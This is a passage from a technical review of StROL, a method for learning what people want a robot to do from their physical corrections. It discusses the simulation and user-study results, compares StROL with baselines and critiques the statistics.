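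People also tended to step in after progress had stalled for a while, and a single bad action predicted interventions poorly. Teegavarapu and colleagues built a simulated person who intervenes based on progress and compared it with one who reacts to individual bad actions and one who intervenes at random. They then ranked six learning algorithms by their final success rates with each simulated person and with four real people. Only the progress-based simulation gave the same ranking as the real people. However, it predicted individual interventions badly, since only 17.5% of the moments it flagged were real interventions.

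Mehta and colleagues vary the amount of noise and bias in their simulated people, but the errors are always normally distributed. A different kind of simulated person could change which method performs best, which is a reason for caution about any comparison of StROL with One and MOF that relies on simulated people.

Q-OIL, the learning method that Teegavarapu and colleagues propose, treats corrections as hints about what to try. The robot receives a small bonus for actions taken during a takeover, which encourages it to explore similar ones. A separate value estimate that excludes the bonus keeps the bonus from spreading back to the states before the takeover, where the robot was failing. The bonus has less effect as people intervene less. On a task where two arms put a bottle into the side pocket of a backpack, Q-OIL succeeded in 50% of attempts, while the strongest alternative never completed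 the task.

Q-OIL also gets a reward when the task succeeds, which can reveal that a correction was bad. StROL learns about the objective only from the person, so only its prior and human model can counteract misleading pushes.

### Preferences that the robot has no feature for

StROL also assumes that the robot's features can express what the person wants. In the earlier example, the woman pushes the arm away from her body, but the robot has no feature for distance from people. If her push happens to change a known feature by 0.3, the plain rule learns a false preference of 0.3. With the two-peaked prior, StROL could double this to 0.6, because it treats a weak push as understating a strong preference. MOF would probably shrink the update instead.

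Mehta and colleagues leave the choice of human model open, so designers could include simulated people who push for unrelated reasons. The network would learn to respond less to those pushes, but it would also respond less to people who really are timid.

Another option is to let people correct the scene instead of the robot. *Environment Edits as a Corrective Signal for Reward Learning* (Ngui, McBeth and Amato, 2026) proposes that the robot replay the same motion while the person rearranges the scene until the motion is acceptable. When someone drags the robot's arm away from a laptop, they also change the arm's distance to everything else on the table. If they move the laptop instead and the arm's motion stays the same, only the laptop can explain the edit. People can also express preferences that they couldn't convey by pushing the arm, such as keeping a cup on the table away from the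 laptop.

The FERRET method learns new features from examples in which either the arm or an object moves from an unacceptable position to an acceptable one. In one test, a cup stood next to a laptop, and only the laptop mattered. None of the models could learn this from arm movements. A model that describes each object by its position relative to the robot's hand learned a feature close to the true one from laptop movements. Two more flexible models marked too wide an area as undesirable, and an earlier method that learns only from arm movements failed to link the feature to the laptop.

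Ngui and colleagues generated all the examples themselves and haven't yet run a user study. FERRET learns features but not how much the person cares about each one, so a robot would still need a method like StROL to find the weights. The robot also has to replay its motion while the person edits the scene, so this kind of teaching seems better suited to preparing for a task than to correcting a robot during one.

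## What the simulations and the user study found

StROL's robustness depends on its prior and its human model, so Mehta and colleagues tested it when these assumptions were right and when they were wrong. They ran one simulation of driving and one of a robot arm, then asked twelve people to teach a real arm.

### Two simulations

In the Highway simulation, a robot car drives ahead of a human-driven car on a two-lane road. The robot observes the simulated driver, who is not deliberately teaching it, and tries to infer their driving style from three features: the distance between the cars, the robot car's speed, and the heading of the human's car, which shows whether it is changing lanes. In the prior, drivers either change lanes and overtake, or keep a minimum distance and stay behind until the robot car moves over. Mehta and colleagues simulated 250 drivers and measured the error ‖θ* − θ‖,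 the distance between the true and learned weights.

In the Robot simulation, 100 simulated teachers each made five corrections to a robot arm near a cup and a plate. The arm replanned its path after each correction. The prior again had two peaks, since a teacher probably wanted the arm either to reach the plate and avoid the cup or to do the reverse. The measure here was regret.

Mehta and colleagues compared StROL with the plain rule, which they call Gradient, and with One and MOF. The fourth baseline, e2e ("end-to-end"), tests whether the designer's original rule is worth keeping. It uses the same neural network as StROL but drops that rule, so that g̃ = ĝ. Every method started from the average of the prior.

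StROL and e2e trained on simulated people with no bias. The noise had a spread of 10% of the largest possible action in Highway and 25% in Robot. The researchers tested four conditions. They kept these settings in the first, removed the noise in the second, and raised both noise and bias to 50% in the third. In the fourth, they drew people's true weights from a uniform distribution instead of the two-peaked prior used in training.

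VT-Collab's code repository lists the results. The figures after the ± signs appear to be standard deviations.

**Highway: error in the learned weights**

| Method | Same as training | No noise or bias | 50% noise, 50% bias | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.59 ± 0.36 | 0.55 ± 0.36 | 1.18 ± 0.48 | 1.07 ± 0.43 |
| One | 0.51 ± 0.37 | 0.53 ± 0.35 | 1.18 ± 0.41 | 1.10 ± 0.45 |
| MOF | 0.58 ± 0.36 | 0.56 ± 0.37 | 1.08 ± 0.48 | 1.01 ± 0.42 |
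| e2e | 0.48 ± 0.08 | 0.48 ± 0.08 | 1.18 ± 0.60 | 0.98 ± 0.40 |
| StROL | 0.31 ± 0.06 | 0.30 ± 0.08 | 1.09 ± 0.60 | 0.10 ± 0.42 (probably a misprint) |

**Robot: regret**

| Method | Same as training | No noise or bias | 50% noise, 50% bias | Uniform prior |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient | 0.18 ± 0.37 | 0.10 ± 0.26 | 0.77 ± 0.84 | 0.17 ± 0.47 |
| One | 0.20 ± 0.38 | 0.14 ± 0.33 | 0.44 ± 0.68 | 0.18 ± 0.50 |
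| MOF | 0.12 ± 0.29 | 0.06 ± 0.18 | 0.47 ± 0.59 | 0.18 ± 0.46 |
| e2e | 3.69 ± 0.89 | 3.86 ± 0.95 | 3.25 ± 1.36 | 1.12 ± 0.49 |
| StROL | 0.001 ± 0.004 | 0.01 ± 0.08 | 0.16 ± 0.83 | 0.12 ± 0.34 |

When people behaved as they had in training, StROL did significantly better than every other method in both simulations. In the Robot simulation, its regret was close to zero, which means the arm followed an almost ideal path.

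In Highway, e2e came second, but in Robot it had by far the highest regret. Mehta and colleagues suggest that Highway is simpler because a driver's lane changes reveal their style, whereas the meaning of a push in Robot also depends on where the arm is. They conclude that the original rule matters more as tasks get more complex. Longer training might also have helped e2e, since the Robot networks trained for only 500 rounds.

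### Robustness or prior knowledge?

StROL's advantage in these tests could come from handling noise better or from using information about which preferences are likely. The condition without noise or bias helps separate these explanations. In Highway, StROL's error was 0.28 lower than Gradient's under the training conditions and still 0.25 lower when the drivers made no random errors, so most of the advantage there had little to do with noise. In Robot, removing noise and bias roughly halved the advantage over Gradient, from 0.18 to 0.09.

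The older methods started from the average of the prior but had no other information about it, so they had to search all possible weights, while StROL had been trained on a prior with only two likely answers. Of the baselines, only e2e had learned from the prior. Mehta and colleagues did not test two baselines that might have been fairer: one that runs the plain rule and then rounds the estimate to the nearer of the two answers, and one that keeps a probability for each answer and updates both after every action.

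The Highway results also show that StROL's error stayed at about 0.3 for most drivers, even those who made no mistakes. Mehta and colleagues note that a wrong estimate could lead to a collision, but it's hard to say how much an error of 0.3 matters because they don't report how many collisions occurred or how far apart the two driving styles are in these units.

### Where the advantage disappears

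With 50% noise and 50% bias, all five methods did about equally badly in Highway. StROL's error of 1.09 was not significantly different from that of Gradient (p = 0.051), MOF (p = 0.98) or e2e (p = 0.80). In Robot, StROL still had significantly lower regret than the others, perhaps because it was trained with more noise there. The 50% level was only twice the training level in Robot, compared with five times in Highway. The researchers report no levels in between and always raised noise and bias together, so it's unclear at what level the advantage fades or which of the two hurts performance more.

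StROL also failed severely with some teachers in that Robot test, despite its average regret of 0.16. If the ± figure is a standard deviation and regret can't be negative, a spread of 0.83 around such a small average means that at least one of the 100 teachers ended with a regret above 4, which is worse than the average for e2e. Most of the others must have ended close to zero. The failures may have happened because a misleading push occasionally moved the estimate to the wrong peak of the prior, so the arm went to the cup when the person wanted the plate.

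The advantage also disappeared when people's preferences came from a uniform distribution. In Robot, StROL had the lowest average regret, but the differences from Gradient, One and MOF could easily be due to chance (p = 0.40, 0.30 and 0.31). For Highway, Mehta and colleagues write that the methods again performed similarly. The repository's figure of 0.10 for StROL contradicts this, because it would make StROL about ten times as accurate as its rivals and three times as accurate as it was with the correct prior. The figure was probably meant to be about 1.0.

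Mehta and colleagues had predicted that StROL would be "better than or comparable to the baselines" when people behaved unexpectedly, and they regard these results as support. But the lack of a significant difference doesn't show that two methods are equally good. Judging by the averages, an incorrect prior did not appear to make StROL worse than the plain rule, even though it can prevent some people from teaching the robot what they want. In Robot, this may be partly because regret depends only on the path, so an arm that overestimates how much someone wants it to avoid the cup may still take nearly the right route.

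The paper also states that StROL beats the baselines when the prior is accurate and the human model is inaccurate. The Robot results support this, but the Highway results under heavy noise and bias don't.

In both simulations, the robot had every feature it needed. This is reasonable for a test of noise and bias, but it leaves out the situation MOF was designed for, in which a person cares about something the robot can't represent.

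### Three further tests

The first of three additional tests in the Robot environment varied λ, the weight of the correction term. With an incorrect prior, StROL performed about as well as the older methods at λ = 0.1 and λ = 1, but its performance moved towards that of e2e as λ rose to 10.

Surprisingly, the choice of λ mattered little when Mehta used a correct prior. If the usual limit on the network's output applied, the correction at λ = 0.1 could be at most a tenth as long as the plain update, which is too short to repair a badly exaggerated push. Perhaps small changes were enough to steer the arm towards the right object, or the results varied too much between runs to show a difference.

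In the second test, the simulated teacher changed preference during the interaction, making two corrections for one of the likely preferences and then three for the other. StROL ended with lower regret than the baselines, presumably because a single correction can move its estimate most of the way from one preference to the other. Both preferences were in the prior, so the test doesn't show how StROL would respond if someone switched to an unexpected one.

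For the third test, the researchers trained StROL with a uniform prior, so it had no information about which preferences were likely. During training, it learned from simulated people with a constant bias of 25% of the largest action. The simulated people in the test had the same bias, plus random noise that was absent from training. StROL again had lower regret than every baseline.

This is the best evidence that the human model is useful by itself, but the older methods had no information about the bias. If designers know that people always push a certain amount too far to one side, they could subtract that amount from each push before applying the plain rule, without a neural network. The researchers didn't include this simple fix as a baseline.

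### Teaching a real arm

The user study had twelve participants from Virginia Tech, six of them women, with an average age of 23.5. Each taught a seven-jointed Franka Emika Panda arm that was carrying a cup across a table with a plate and a pitcher on it. The arm began every trial with random weights, and participants pushed it to correct its path. There were three tasks:

1. Carry the cup to the plate, close to the table and away from the pitcher.
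2. Do the same, but also turn the cup upright, since it starts tilted.
3. Keep the cup upright and move away from the plate, the pitcher and the table.

Participants did all three tasks with One, MOF and StROL. The researchers varied the order of the methods between participants so that practice or fatigue wouldn't favour any one method, and they erased everything the robot had learned between trials.

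StROL had been trained only on simulated people with 25% noise and no bias. Its prior had three or four peaks, including ones at the preferences for the first two tasks but not the third.

| Average over all tasks | One | MOF | StROL |
|---|---|---|---|
| Regret | 4.90 | 2.42 | 1.03 |
| Time spent correcting | 2.50 s | 2.22 s | 1.38 s |

StROL was significantly better than the other two methods on both measures. Its regret was 57% lower than MOF's, and people spent 38% less time pushing. This is encouraging because StROL had never learned from a real person, and normally distributed noise poorly describes how people make corrections.

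Correction time is hard to interpret by itself because people may stop when they are satisfied or when they give up. With One and MOF, some participants gave up after a few corrections and left the robot with high regret, while others kept pushing the robot for a long time with no better result. StROL's regret was consistently lower, so its shorter correction times probably reflect easier teaching.

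Participants also rated StROL as more intuitive to teach and better at learning the task, on seven-point scales. Both differences were significant, but the analysis overstates the evidence. The test for intuitiveness, F(2, 70) = 21.3, has the degrees of freedom for 36 independent raters, but there were only twelve participants, who each rated every method once on each of three tasks. These ratings are not independent, because someone who likes a method on one task will probably like it on the next. The differences are large enough that they might well remain significant in a better analysis. The tests of regret and correction time don't have this problem, because their degrees of freedom match twelve participants.

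### What the user study leaves open

Before each task, the robot showed participants the ideal path, so they knew exactly what to teach. This let the researchers calculate regret, which requires knowing the true objective. But people in a kitchen or a workshop may not have such a clear path in mind, and what they want may change as they watch the robot.

The researchers also chose the tasks and the prior. For the first two tasks, the correct answer was one of three or four possibilities StROL had trained on. Designers of a household robot would have to guess what people are likely to want, and the study doesn't show how accurate their guesses would need to be.

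The third task could have provided some evidence about this, but Mehta and colleagues report averages over all three tasks. StROL would still have the better average if it did much better on the first two tasks and no better on the third. They do say that StROL's regret was consistently lower across participants and tasks, which suggests that it at least didn't fail badly on the third. That task was also only partly unfamiliar. Like the second, it required the robot to avoid the pitcher and keep the cup upright, so two of its four preferences matched a peak in the prior.

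No participants taught the arm with the plain rule, Gradient, so the study shows that StROL did better than two other modifications of that rule, but not how much the correction term improves on the rule itself. That improvement can't be inferred from the simulations either, because Gradient had slightly lower regret than One in three of the four Robot conditions but much higher regret with heavy noise and bias. Mehta and colleagues also don't describe how they calibrated MOF for the study, although its performance can depend heavily on its settings.

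### Training time and delay

Training StROL takes little compute. On a computer with eight processor cores and no graphics card, it took about 10 minutes for the Robot simulation, 45 minutes for the user study and 105 minutes for Highway. For the user study, the researchers used one network for the first task and another for the other two, which have an additional feature.

During the study, the robot took about two to four seconds to update its estimate after someone gave feedback. Participants spent an average of only 1.38 seconds per trial correcting it with StROL, so they could often have finished a push before the robot responded. Ideally, the arm would adapt while the person was still holding it. One and MOF had a similar delay, so the correction network was probably not the main cause. VT-Collab notes that the delay may be different on other hardware.

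### Later tests

As of late 2026, no one appears to have independently replicated these experiments or compared StROL directly with a newer method. Mehta's dissertation repeats the original results and adds the tests of λ and changing preferences. Losey's overview of the group's research contains no new experiments on StROL.

Other groups have chosen different baselines. Ngui and colleagues cite StROL as a way to make learning from corrections more robust but compare FERRET only with FERL, an earlier method for learning new features. Wang and Fitzgerald adapted their baseline from MILE, which learns from when and how people intervene. The corrections they recorded could be useful for testing StROL's human model, but a full test would need a robot that learns as people push it, because each update changes what people do next.
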